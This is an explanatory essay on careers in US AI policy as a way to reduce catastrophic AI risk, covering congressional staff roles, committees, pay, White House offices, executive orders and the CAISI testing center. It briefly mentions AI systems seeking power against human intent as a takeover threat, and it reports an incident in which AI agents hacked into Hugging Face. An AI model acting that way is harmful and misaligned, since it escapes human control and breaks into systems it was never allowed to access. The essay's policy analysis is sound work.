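# Careers in US AI policy as a way to reduce AI risk: routes, skills, neglectedness and evidence of effect

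## What is a career in US AI policy, and how is it meant to reduce risk?

US AI policy consists of the laws, rules, spending, standards and official decisions that shape how companies build AI and how people use it. People work on it in Congress, the White House, federal agencies and state governments, and outside government in think tanks (organisations that research policies and try to persuade officials to adopt them), advocacy groups and AI companies. Some of them chose the field to reduce catastrophic risk, the chance that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. Much of the published case for doing so comes from 80,000 Hours, a British charity that gives career advice.

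80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* lists several dangers from AI. AI systems might seek power against human intent. People might also use AI to make pathogens, to keep a dictatorship in power permanently through surveillance, or to fight wars in ways that upset nuclear deterrence. Competition probably makes most of these dangers worse. A company that spends six months on safety tests loses ground to a rival that skips them, so each company has a reason to skimp even if all would prefer that nobody did. A government can set the same rules for every company under its authority, so that careful companies don't lose ground to less careful ones. This coordination problem is central to 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019), though the article also warns that some kinds of government involvement could speed up the race.

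*AI policy in the US government*, the current career review from the charity 80,000 Hours, favors Washington in particular because the US has jurisdiction over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and over key parts of the supply chain for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the Commerce Department, can stop American firms from selling advanced chips abroad. This gives US officials some influence over foreign developers too, though much less than they have over companies in the US.

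Which policy a person should work on depends on which danger worries them most. For misuse, 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* suggests liability rules that make companies pay for serious harm. For conflict between countries, it suggests international agreements, or safety conditions on access to the best chips. For AI takeover, it suggests mandatory safety tests before a company deploys a powerful system, and funding for research to make such systems easier to secure and audit.

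### From a job to a lower risk

The argument for these careers is a causal chain with five links:

1. A person gets a post.
2. The post gives that person influence over a decision.
3. The decision becomes a law, a rule, a budget line or a technical standard.
4. Companies or governments act differently because of it.
5. The risk falls.

Suppose a software engineer joins the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. A senator wants a bill on testing AI models, and the engineer drafts the clause that specifies which models must be tested and for what. Congress passes the bill. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, then finds that a new model gives real help with making a pathogen, and the company delays its release until it has fixed the problem. People who take such jobs hope for roughly this kind of result.

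### How federal policy is made

A federal law starts as a bill, which goes to the House or Senate committee responsible for its subject. Committee staff do much of the drafting, and members can amend the bill or kill it by never taking it up. To become law, a bill then needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Bills on a single subject rarely get that far. As 80,000 Hours explains, most policy changes have to be attached to a "must-pass" bill, such as the yearly National Defense Authorization Act or the bills that fund the government. Funding decisions, or appropriations, are also policy, because an agency can do little to carry out a legal duty without money. The president proposes a budget of roughly $6 trillion, and Congress decides the final figures.

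The president can also act without Congress by signing an executive order, which directs the agencies. This can be very fast. George W. Bush signed an order to freeze the assets of terrorist organisations 12 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. But an order can't override a law, courts can strike it down, and the next president can revoke it. Agencies work out the details of both laws and orders. They write binding rules, often after public comment, set technical standards, run tests, and enforce existing laws and rules. Chip export controls show how much the executive branch can do by itself. The first Trump administration mainly blacklisted particular Chinese firms such as Huawei, the Biden administration extended the restrictions to whole categories of advanced chips, and in 2025 Trump rolled back the broad controls.

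### Where the chain can break

Many people never get an influential post. Most federal jobs require US citizenship, many go only to people from one party, and few people start out in the White House. The usual advice is therefore to build career capital first, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that make later jobs easier to get and do well. An intern in Congress may spend much of the day answering phones, but also meets people and learns how Congress works. Building career capital takes time, possibly years, spent on subjects other than AI.

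A post can also carry less influence than its title suggests. Still, specialists can shape policy, because elected officials cover so many subjects that they rely heavily on specialists to form decisions as well as carry them out. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees who spoke to 80,000 Hours for the 2019 article could name a large good effect they had had, sometimes involving hundreds of millions of dollars, though the charity could not verify these accounts. The employees said they had more often stopped a harmful policy than started a good one. In the same article, 80,000 Hours concedes that so many people influence any decision that most of an official's work won't change the outcome, and that it is hard to predict which part of government will make the key decisions on AI.

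A person can influence policy and still make no difference, if whoever would otherwise have had the job would have made the same decisions. If the engineer had turned the committee job down, somebody else would have drafted the clause, perhaps just as well. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a person in a job and what would have happened without them. In its advice on running for office, 80,000 Hours tells readers that they have a good chance of doing better than "whoever you'd replace", since they probably know more than most about catastrophic risks. But the 2019 article says that the charity does not know how far concern for AI's long-term effects leads to better decisions than a typical talented official would make.

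Timing also matters. A policy window is a short period when events make a previously impossible policy change possible. In 1906, Congress passed new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about the meatpacking industry. It passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, about six weeks after the September 11 attacks. Someone who starts learning a subject after the window opens is probably too late to do much, but someone who spends ten years preparing may find that it never opens, or that it opens while the other party is in power. Wins can also be temporary, as the chip controls were, and Congress can override state laws.

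A law reduces risk only if it changes what people do. According to the current review from 80,000 Hours, implementation (drafting language that holds up and negotiating between agencies) is often a bigger bottleneck than a shortage of good ideas. Michael Dickens, who surveyed 77 organisations in and around AI safety for the research group Rethink Priorities, argues that research on AI safety or AI policy also reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. Dickens thinks advocacy from outside government, which would prompt that action, is neglected.

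Finally, companies may comply without the risk falling. The review gives the opioid epidemic as an example. Voters wanted federal action and Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but these dealt mainly with prescriptions while the threat was moving to illegally produced fentanyl, and deaths kept rising through 2022. AI changes faster than drug markets. In a recent poll that the review cites, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. This is a reason to expect more regulation, but it gives little reason to think the regulation will work.

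Because all the links have to hold, modest doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the whole. As a rough illustration, five links that each hold half the time, independently of one another, hold together about 3% of the time. 80,000 Hours accepted this in 2019 and added conditions about the world itself:

- Coordination on AI must be hard enough that it won't happen anyway, yet not hopeless. Governments did curb the gases that destroy the ozone layer, but about three decades of climate talks have not stopped global carbon emissions from rising.
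- There must be critical junctures, moments when choices lock in a good or bad course for a long time, and officials must be able to affect them. The article itself raises the industrial revolution as a worrying case: a smart, motivated person living through it might have struggled to make it go any better in the long run.

The article concludes that the median person in AI policy will have little impact. It still recommends the path because of its expected value, which is the sum of the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. A small chance of helping to avert a catastrophe can outweigh a large chance of achieving nothing, so someone who accepts this reasoning can agree with nearly every doubt above and still take the job.

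### How the argument developed

The charity published its first detailed guide to the field, Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, around June 2017, when Wiblin (2017) introduced it to podcast listeners in *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*. The guide used "policy" broadly, to cover decisions about AI by companies and other bodies as well as by governments. Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted people to start early because solutions could take a long time to implement, some questions are easier to handle before interests become entrenched, and nobody could rule out sudden advances.

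The guide also applied, without naming it, a common test for choosing problems, which considers scale (how much harm a problem could do), neglectedness (how few people and how little money already go to it, relative to its size) and tractability (how much progress extra work would bring). Brundage estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work dealt with the highly capable systems that might come later, rather than with driverless cars or drones, so the long-term questions counted as neglected. The case for tractability was thinner, resting on a remark that recent experience suggested steady progress was possible. Brundage rated research above advocacy for the time being because there were few good proposals to advocate.

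Niel Bowerman's 2019 article, which 80,000 Hours revised in July 2023, moved the focus to the US government. It argued that the government was powerful and short of AI expertise, that individuals inside it could matter, and that a government career would leave people well placed to work on other problems if AI policy came to nothing. It estimated that perhaps 200 people should try this path, assuming that at least 20 senior offices should have somebody who understands advanced AI and that about one entrant in ten reaches a senior role. Even so, it advised readers who could get a policy job at a leading AI company to prefer it over a similarly senior one in Washington.

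The 80,000 Hours article relied mostly on interviews. Nine of the people interviewed worked in government: three senior officials, three congressional staffers and three federal employees with science or technology jobs. The charity also spoke to several people who advise the government from outside, to researchers at universities and AI labs, and to experts at nonprofits and foundations. Talking to these people is a sensible way to find out what the jobs are like, but a poor way to find out how often the jobs change anything, since senior officials are by definition people for whom the path worked.

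According to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*, the charity had received about £45 million by January 2026, more than £20 million of it from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). As Open Philanthropy, it had its own AI policy researchers and published a list of the kinds of people it wanted to see in AI governance. 80,000 Hours discloses the funding, and the arguments should be judged on their merits, but the two organisations' agreement shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

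In August 2024 the charity 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its list of careers, above technical AI safety research. It gave many reasons, including that there were many more jobs than before, governments seemed readier to act, and companies had begun to push back against rules. People with technical skills were also using them in policy, for instance to design tests for dangerous capabilities. Even a technical breakthrough would need policy to support it, because some companies might not adopt it otherwise. Work in the field had once largely meant researching half-formed ideas, but by 2024 there were concrete proposals to support or oppose.

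The November 2025 guide to institutions compared the White House, federal agencies, Congress, state governments, and think tanks and advocacy groups as places to work. A summary three months later was titled *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (80,000 Hours, 2026). 80,000 Hours seems to have since dropped the strict ranking. Its *Top career paths*, an undated later list, marks six paths as a "key bottleneck", including US electoral politics and the technical side of governance, but not AI policy jobs in the US government. The charity's current review of those jobs, which it describes as a medium-depth investigation, still says that the work may be the best way for people who suit it to have a social impact. It also tells them to expect real uncertainty about whether a policy they helped to enact did any good.

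## Which jobs in Congress bear on AI risk?

Two kinds of staff do most of the reading, drafting and negotiating in Congress. Personal office staff work for one member across many subjects, while committee staff work on the subjects their committee controls.

### What the staff do

Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted about 15 people in each House member's office, around eight in Washington and the rest in the member's district. In Washington, interns and staff assistants answer phones and greet visitors, and legislative correspondents draft replies to constituents' letters. Legislative assistants are the most junior staff with substantial policy work. Each covers several subjects, tells the member what to expect from a vote, and drafts bills and questions. A legislative director supervises them and helps decide which bills the member will push, and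 a chief of staff runs the office.

Job titles are only a rough guide to duties because each member sets their own office's employment practices. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025) therefore bases its account of typical duties on job advertisements.

Committee staff include professional staff members, who specialise in a subject, and counsels, who are lawyers that draft legislation and run investigations. The chair hires the majority party's staff, and the minority's senior member, called the ranking member, hires a separate and usually smaller staff. A staff director manages each staff.

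Technical knowledge mostly passes from committees to personal offices. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) describes how committee staff prepare briefings for the committee's members, which personal staff then interpret and adjust to their own member's priorities. A committee aide's understanding or misunderstanding of how companies test for dangerous capabilities can therefore spread to dozens of offices.

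### How an aide shapes a bill, a hearing or a letter

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in late June 2026. It would require frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. About a month later, OpenAI revealed that many AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. According to Irwin, no other bill would have forced OpenAI to disclose the attack.

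Official records name a bill's sponsors but not the aides who worked on it, so outsiders can't easily tell who wrote which clause. Usually, an aide to the sponsor first turns the member's aim into specific requirements, such as which companies must report, what they must report, to whom and how fast. Lawyers in the House's Office of the Legislative Counsel then turn those requirements into legal text. Small choices in wording can matter a lot. If "security breach" covered only outsiders breaking into an AI company, a company whose own agents broke into somebody else's systems might have nothing to report.

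The aide then looks for cosponsors, ideally from both parties, and hears from companies and advocates who want changes. Once the House refers the bill to a committee, that committee's staff usually have more influence over it than the sponsor's staff. They advise the chair on whether to hold a hearing or a markup (a meeting where members amend a bill and vote on it), and they often rewrite the text beforehand. If the bill stalls, its supporters can try to attach it to a must-pass bill. Moran also cosponsors three export control bills that could end up in the annual defense bill this way.

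Hearings depend on staff just as much, because staff suggest the topic, find the witnesses and write most of the questions. *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026) describes an unusually thorough example, a House Judiciary subcommittee's investigation of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook from 2019 to 2020. Over 16 months, the subcommittee received nearly 1.3 million documents, took submissions from 60 antitrust experts and interviewed more than 240 people, including competitors and former employees. When the four chief executives testified in July 2020, they were surprised by how specific the questions were.

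Lenhart, who worked in Congress as a technologist and aide from 2020 to 2023 and is arguing for bigger staffs, says the shortage of staff has contributed to shallow investigations that consist of a letter, a press release and a hearing made for TikTok. Even on her account, serious staff work didn't guarantee a statute, since her other example of it, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022, never became law.

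Letters are the quickest tool. An aide can draft one to a company or an agency in a day or two, and sending it doesn't require a vote. The recipient can usually ignore it unless a committee is willing to follow up with a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents.

### Which committees matter for AI

No single committee controls AI policy. The table combines the list of committees in 80,000 Hours' current career review with Petersen's count of House staff. The counts include all full-committee staff, most of whom work on other subjects.

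| Committee | What it controls that bears on AI | House staff, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce | Commercial AI regulation, consumer protection | 88 |
| House Science, Space, and Technology | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (the parent agency of CAISI), research funding, national laboratories | 44 |
| Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | AI research, industry standards, competition with China | n/a |
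| Judiciary (both chambers) | In the Senate, AI harms, deepfakes and bias; in the House, mostly copyright and patents | 70 |
| Armed Services (both) | Autonomous weapons, military purchasing, military cyber systems | 56 |
| Intelligence (both) | China's AI, cyber intelligence, national security uses | 35 |
| Appropriations (both) | Money for agencies and AI research | 137 |

A committee's name can mislead people about how much its work bears on AI risk. The House Judiciary Committee has a subcommittee with "Artificial Intelligence" in its title, but it deals mainly with disputes such as whether companies may train models on copyrighted work. Appropriations doesn't have AI in its name, but its staff help decide how many people CAISI can hire to test models. 80,000 Hours thinks people underrate Appropriations.

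The charity's list also leaves out House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, which oversee export controls. Someone who thinks chip sales to China are the most important issue should probably consider those two committees before most of the ones in the table.

### How much expertise Congress has

House committees employed 2,233 people in 1992 and 1,170 in 2023, a fall of 48%. Most of that fall came in a single year, when the number dropped from 1,947 to 1,258 under Speaker Newt Gingrich. Republicans had just won the House after campaigning in 1994 on the *Contract with America*, which promised to cut committee staff by a third. The number recovered to 1,508 by 2010, then gradually fell again.

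These counts come from House telephone directories, which can miss people or list them after they have left. From 2020 on, Petersen also stopped counting people twice, which took about 250 off each year's total for the whole House. This may explain part of the recent dip, but it can't explain the drop of almost 700 in 1995.

With fewer committee specialists, members rely more on other people for expertise, including lobbyists. Bradford Fitch of the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that studies how Congress works, compared three people who had worked on the same annual defense bill. The executive branch official and the defense contractor's lobbyist each had 30 years of experience, and the official earned nearly $200,000. The aide to a member of the House Armed Services Committee had four years of experience and earned a tenth of what the lobbyist did. The comparison is only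 an illustration, but it helps show why a well-informed aide might be useful.

Irwin found in October 2026 that, across 441 House offices, no member appeared to employ a personal staffer who worked only on AI. Moran then advertised one such post, an AI fellow for the Congress that begins in January 2027, with expertise in AI, policy research or national security. He told Irwin that in other offices the person who handles AI also handles several other issues. The finding covers only people whom House members recruit directly. It excludes committee staff, and outside fellowship programmes also place AI specialists in congressional offices.

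Congress used to have its own technology advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in the 1970s and studied subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of polygraph tests. Gingrich's majority closed it in 1995. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Max Moran (2026) argues that the office gave members a source of information other than industry. Moran, who works for the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group hostile to corporate influence, calls the office a resounding success but says little about what its critics disliked.

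Members have tried several times to bring the office back. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced the latest bill in late October 2026 with one Republican and three Democratic cosponsors. It would create a Congressional Office of Technology, which would have to answer members' questions within two weeks. Scientists and engineers could join it for up to a year while on leave from universities or companies. Earlier bills did not advance, and this one will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January. It also specifies no funding, though the most recent request was for a modest $6 million. Congress closed the old office by withdrawing its funding, so a new one would need the support of appropriators above all.

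Two other bodies have partly filled the gap. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) acts as shared nonpartisan staff for all members and committees. Its analysts write reports and answer questions, but don't recommend policies. The Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies and programmes, recommends improvements, and has a science and technology team. An analyst at either can explain AI to both parties and doesn't lose the job when the majority changes. But neither body decides policy, so if CRS explains how a testing requirement could fail, somebody on a committee still has to rewrite the clause.

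### Does the Senate outrank the House?

A common and roughly correct rule of thumb is that it is better to work in the Senate than the House, for a committee than in a personal office, and for the majority than the minority. But someone who followed it mechanically could easily end up in the wrong job.

A senator has one vote in 100, and a representative one in 435. Only the Senate confirms agency heads and approves treaties, which matters to anyone who hopes for an international agreement on AI. The Senate also has more staff per member. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (2023) counted 6,019 staff, or about 60 per senator. The House had about 21 per member in the same year. Both figures include committee and administrative staff. Senate aides can therefore specialise more, but in a House office with eight people in Washington, a fairly junior aide may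 brief the member personally. The antitrust investigation, the privacy bill and the AI Incident Reporting Act also came from the House.

The preference for committees has better support. Committee staff have much more say than personal staff over whether a bill advances. 80,000 Hours considers committee jobs more prestigious and more influential on AI, but harder to get, and suggests starting with a member who is active on AI and moving to a committee later. Personal staff can still get a bill written and introduced. Representative Nathaniel Moran, for example, introduced one of the few bills aimed at dangerous capabilities, although he doesn't sit on the main committees for AI legislation and his one technology-focused committee, on China, can't send bills to the House floor.

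Being in the majority matters a great deal in the House, because the majority chooses which bills get a hearing and who can issue subpoenas. But majorities change, and someone who took a job with the Democratic minority on the House Science Committee in 2025, perhaps as a second choice, can expect to be in the majority in January 2027.

The subject a staffer works on probably matters more than any of these factors. A majority counsel who handles immigration for the Senate Judiciary Committee outranks a House legislative assistant on all of them, but the assistant does far more work on AI if their member wants to write AI bills.

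### What the 2026 midterms change

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January. Personal offices and committees are now hiring at the same time. *Former federal employees urged to apply for thousands of congressional staff jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that lawmakers want people with federal agency experience to apply, partly to improve oversight. The majority party hires most committee staff, so Democrats will choose most of Congress's few AI specialists, and some Republican committee aides will need new jobs.

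Few of the open jobs will be mainly about AI. The most visible demand is for lawyers to investigate the Trump administration (Macagnone, 2026, *Now hiring*). The House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Job Opportunities* (2025) page, updated the day after the election, advertises for counsels and professional staff for the new Congress. It says that these are not entry-level jobs, that ideal candidates have at least three years of legal or related experience, and that earlier work in Congress is highly valued.

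Newcomers often have a better chance of being hired by a newly elected member, who has to staff a whole office within a few weeks. The House runs a *New Member Resume Bank* to help these members hire, and Democrats and Republicans apply to it separately.

President Trump can still veto any AI bill, so Republican votes remain essential. Irwin writes that most Republican politicians are reluctant to discuss the risks of an industry so close to Trump. A new aide who helps a willing Republican write a bill that other Republicans can support might do more for AI legislation than another aide in a sympathetic Democratic office, even though the Republican will be in the minority.

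Investigations don't need the president's signature. When the House investigated the four technology companies, Democrats held the House and Trump was president, as will be the case again in 2027. A committee could use the same methods to find out how AI companies test their models. James Melendres, a lawyer whom Macagnone interviewed, expects private companies and other outside parties to be high on the committees' lists. But staff will have many other targets besides AI, and money limits how much a committee can take on. The special committee on the January 6 attack spent about $14 million in less than 18 months on one investigation, compared with the $13.1 million the House spent on its whole Judiciary Committee in 2025.

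### Pay, hours, turnover and promotion

The figures below are 2025 medians, in 2026 dollars, from the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026) and its companion data on committees.

| Post in the House | Median pay |
|---|---|
| Staff assistant, member's office | $61,643 |
| Legislative correspondent, member's office | $62,921 |
| Legislative assistant, member's office | $80,110 |
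| Legislative director, member's office | $122,657 |
| Chief of staff, member's office | $190,046 |
| Minority professional staff member, committee | $103,657 |
| Professional staff member, committee | $129,509 |
| Counsel, committee | $149,718 |
| Staff director, committee | $228,032 |

New entrants will probably earn less than the CRS figures, which include bonuses and cover only people who held the same post in the same place for the whole year. LegiStorm (2026), a company that sells data on Congress, put median pay for House staff assistants at $53,986 before year-end bonuses. The House's minimum salary is $45,000. Across all posts, LegiStorm's medians were $70,882 in the House and $80,215 in the Senate, although Senate staff assistants earned slightly less than those in the House.

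The committee figures are less reliable than those for members' offices because the samples are small. CRS based the median for counsels on 14 people. The median for minority professional staff fell 22% in one year, perhaps more because of who was in the sample than because of actual pay cuts, so I wouldn't read much into the pay gap between them and ordinary professional staff.

The evidence on hours is mostly anecdotal. 80,000 Hours warns of long hours, low job security and burnout. Arya Hariharan, a former chief oversight counsel in the Senate, told Macagnone that new investigators should be "prepared to not sleep very much", but also called Congress a lovely place to work. House employment is at-will, so a member can dismiss an aide at any time. If the member loses an election, everyone in the office loses their job.

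Staff turnover is high. LegiStorm's turnover index, which weights departures by salary, was 0.72 in the House and 0.29 in the Senate in 2025. An index of 0.5 means that people who earned half of an office's pay left within a year. The House figure overstates how many people left Congress, because it counts anyone who moved to another member's office. 2025 was also unusual because many Republicans left for the new administration. But House turnover in 2022 was already the second-highest since at least 2001, according to the Washington Examiner's *House staff turnover stuck at second worst rate ever*. An older survey in the *Congressional Capacity Brief* found that staff had worked in Congress for 3.1 years on average, and that about 65% planned to leave within five years.

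Many members of Congress and their staff become lobbyists. LegiStorm counted 866 who did so in 2025, 60% more than in 2024 and the highest number on record.

High turnover deprives Congress of expertise, but it also opens senior posts to young people. How quickly they rise is unclear. Awan (2026), in *Testimony of Omar Awan*, told House appropriators that members and staff have no shared evidence on how salaries progress over a career. Awan knows the problem from more than 22 years in the House's administrative office, but he also has a stake in it because he now runs HillClimbers, a platform that maps typical promotion paths.

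The U.S. House of Representatives' *2019 Compensation and Diversity Study Report* (2019) found that pay rose by an average of 5.8% for each year on the job. At that rate, a staff assistant would need about 12 years to reach a legislative director's median pay. Many people must get there sooner, since roughly 60% of the staff in the older survey were under 35. Responsibility can come even sooner. The House aide in Fitch's comparison was working on the defense bill after four years.

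## Which jobs in the White House and federal agencies bear on AI risk?

A president can sign an executive order on AI without waiting for Congress, where a bill can stay in committee for years. Trump signed at least seven in 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) covers six, and the seventh, signed in December, targeted state AI laws. White House staff draft these orders, and agency staff have to carry them out.

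### What the White House offices can do

The Executive Office of the President has about 2,000 staff in more than 20 offices, according to 80,000 Hours, and they help the president run an executive branch of about three million people. Three of the offices are especially relevant to AI:

- The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology. It has little money and can't make rules, so its staff get things done mostly by drafting orders and plans and persuading agencies to go along with them.
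- The National Security Council (NSC) coordinates the departments that deal with defence, diplomacy and intelligence. If the Commerce Department wanted to allow a large chip sale abroad and the Defense Department objected, NSC staff might try to broker a compromise.
- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prepares the president's budget request and oversees agencies' regulations. It has also helped decide how agencies use and buy AI. An agency that wants more money to test AI models usually has to convince OMB before it can ask Congress.

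Influence over AI policy can move quickly between offices. In October 2026, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force coordinating federal work on AI. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its other members include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Someone who joined OSTP in 2025 to work on AI policy may now need Clayton's support as well.

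### How an executive order puts agencies to work

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is a good example of how a small staff can direct large agencies. It assigns specific tasks to named officials, most of them with deadlines of 30 or 60 days:

- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, had 30 days to issue directives that other civilian agencies must obey.
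- The Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency inside the Defense Department, had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where government and willing companies find software flaws and coordinate fixes.
- OMB had 30 days to find grant programmes with money that could go to people building AI tools for detecting such flaws.
- The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to create a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. They also had to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

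None of this needed a vote in Congress, because Trump was telling subordinates how to use powers and money they already had. That also limits what an order can do. This one provides no new funds and explicitly says the testing scheme should not be read as a basis for compulsory licensing of AI models. In September 2026 Trump instead asked leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the administration had not explained by early November how it would monitor them.

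Small drafting decisions can change what an order achieves. Earlier drafts of the June order asked for 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). That would have given the government three times as long to find a dangerous capability and warn the operators of power grids or hospitals.

The drafters also gave the NSA's director the job of deciding which models are capable enough for the scheme to cover. The director must consult several other officials but need not consult the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits. Someone who wants a say in that decision would therefore probably do best to work at the NSA, at CISA or for the National Cyber Director in the White House.

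### One adviser's few months

Dean Ball, who had been writing about AI policy outside government, joined OSTP as a senior policy adviser in April 2025. He was the main staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, which Trump released in July. Ball left in August.

The plan identified nearly a hundred actions for the federal government, some of which went to CAISI. Trump told CAISI to work with leading developers on protecting the private sector from AI security risks, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*. By the time CAISI announced new testing agreements in May 2026, it had also renegotiated its older ones, partly to fit the plan. So the plan, which Ball worked on for a few months, was still affecting CAISI's dealings with AI companies about nine months after Ball left. It is much less clear how much of this was Ball's doing, since such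 a plan has to satisfy many senior officials, and another drafter might have included the same tasks.

Ball wrote that a White House workday could change "at a moment's notice" from merely a lot of work to almost unimaginable pressure. 80,000 Hours warns that staff there constantly react to headlines and crises, which makes it hard to concentrate on long-term priorities. This is a drawback for someone whose main concern is a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

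### Which agencies have which powers

| Agency | What it can do about AI | Can it compel AI companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce) | Decides which chips and other goods need an export licence, and for which destinations | Yes, over exports |
| CAISI (Commerce) | Tests models, writes voluntary guidelines | No |
| Department of Energy | Runs national laboratories and supercomputers, studies AI threats to the power grid | Rarely |
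| Department of Defense | Buys, tests and uses military AI, funds research | Mainly through contracts |
| Department of State | Negotiates with other governments | No |
| Intelligence agencies | Track foreign AI programmes and dangerous uses of AI | Rarely |
| Federal Trade Commission | Investigates and sues over deception and unfair competition | Yes, under existing law |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security probably has the most direct power over the inputs to advanced AI. Its staff must specify exactly which chips a rule covers, and a badly chosen performance threshold can let a manufacturer design a slightly different chip that the rule doesn't cover. An engineer who spots the gap before the rule comes out could have a large effect. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy also review licence applications, so some export control jobs are outside Commerce.

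Federal departments spent about $11 billion on autonomous military applications in 2024, by 80,000 Hours' count, roughly 1,100 times what CAISI gets in a year. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funded early work on the internet, spends another $4 billion a year on new technologies. But 80,000 Hours sees significant potential for harm in the Department of Defense and has recommended few jobs there. Making autonomous weapons more reliable might prevent accidents, but it might also encourage the military to use them sooner.

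The Energy Department's role has grown since Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, in November 2025. He ordered the department to identify computing resources for it, including the laboratories' supercomputers, and to catalogue suitable scientific datasets within 120 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*. Most of this work is about making AI more useful, but it may still involve important safety decisions, such as whether to train models on data that would help someone make a pathogen.

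The State Department and the intelligence agencies matter most to people who worry about conflict between countries. Diplomats would negotiate any treaty on advanced AI, and intelligence analysts would judge whether the other side was complying. A president would have little reason to sign a treaty without some confidence in that judgement.

### CAISI, the government's model tester

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during an AI safety summit in Britain, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research and standards agency within the Commerce Department. The EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute* gives the institute's initial budget as $10 million and the size of its consortium as more than 280 organisations. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave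 it access to their new models before and after public release (Campus Technology, *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2024).

The Trump administration has renamed the institute twice. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On September 29, 2026, Trump, who found "artificial intelligence" an unattractive name, ordered the executive branch to replace it with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the idea to remarks Trump made in July 2025. CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

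The change in CAISI's instructions matters more than its new names. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's current tasks, which include unclassified tests of whether models pose "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples. CAISI also assesses foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour and is supposed to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. Loss of human control isn't among the examples, although 80,000 Hours wrote in November 2025 that CAISI was building tests for that too. An applicant who cares mainly about AI takeover has reason to ask how much of that work continues.

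CAISI's access to companies has grown under Trump. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Executive Gov, so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some of the work takes place in classified settings.

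All of this depends on the companies' consent. If CAISI found that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, it could tell the developer and the White House, but it couldn't stop the release.

CAISI's legal position is also weak. As of June 2026 no law had established it, so a commerce secretary could reorganise it or change its work without asking Congress. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee voted that month to advance a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law and authorise funding.

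CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At a rough guess of $250,000 per employee for pay and overheads, the whole budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired that person within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head while continuing to run NIST, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

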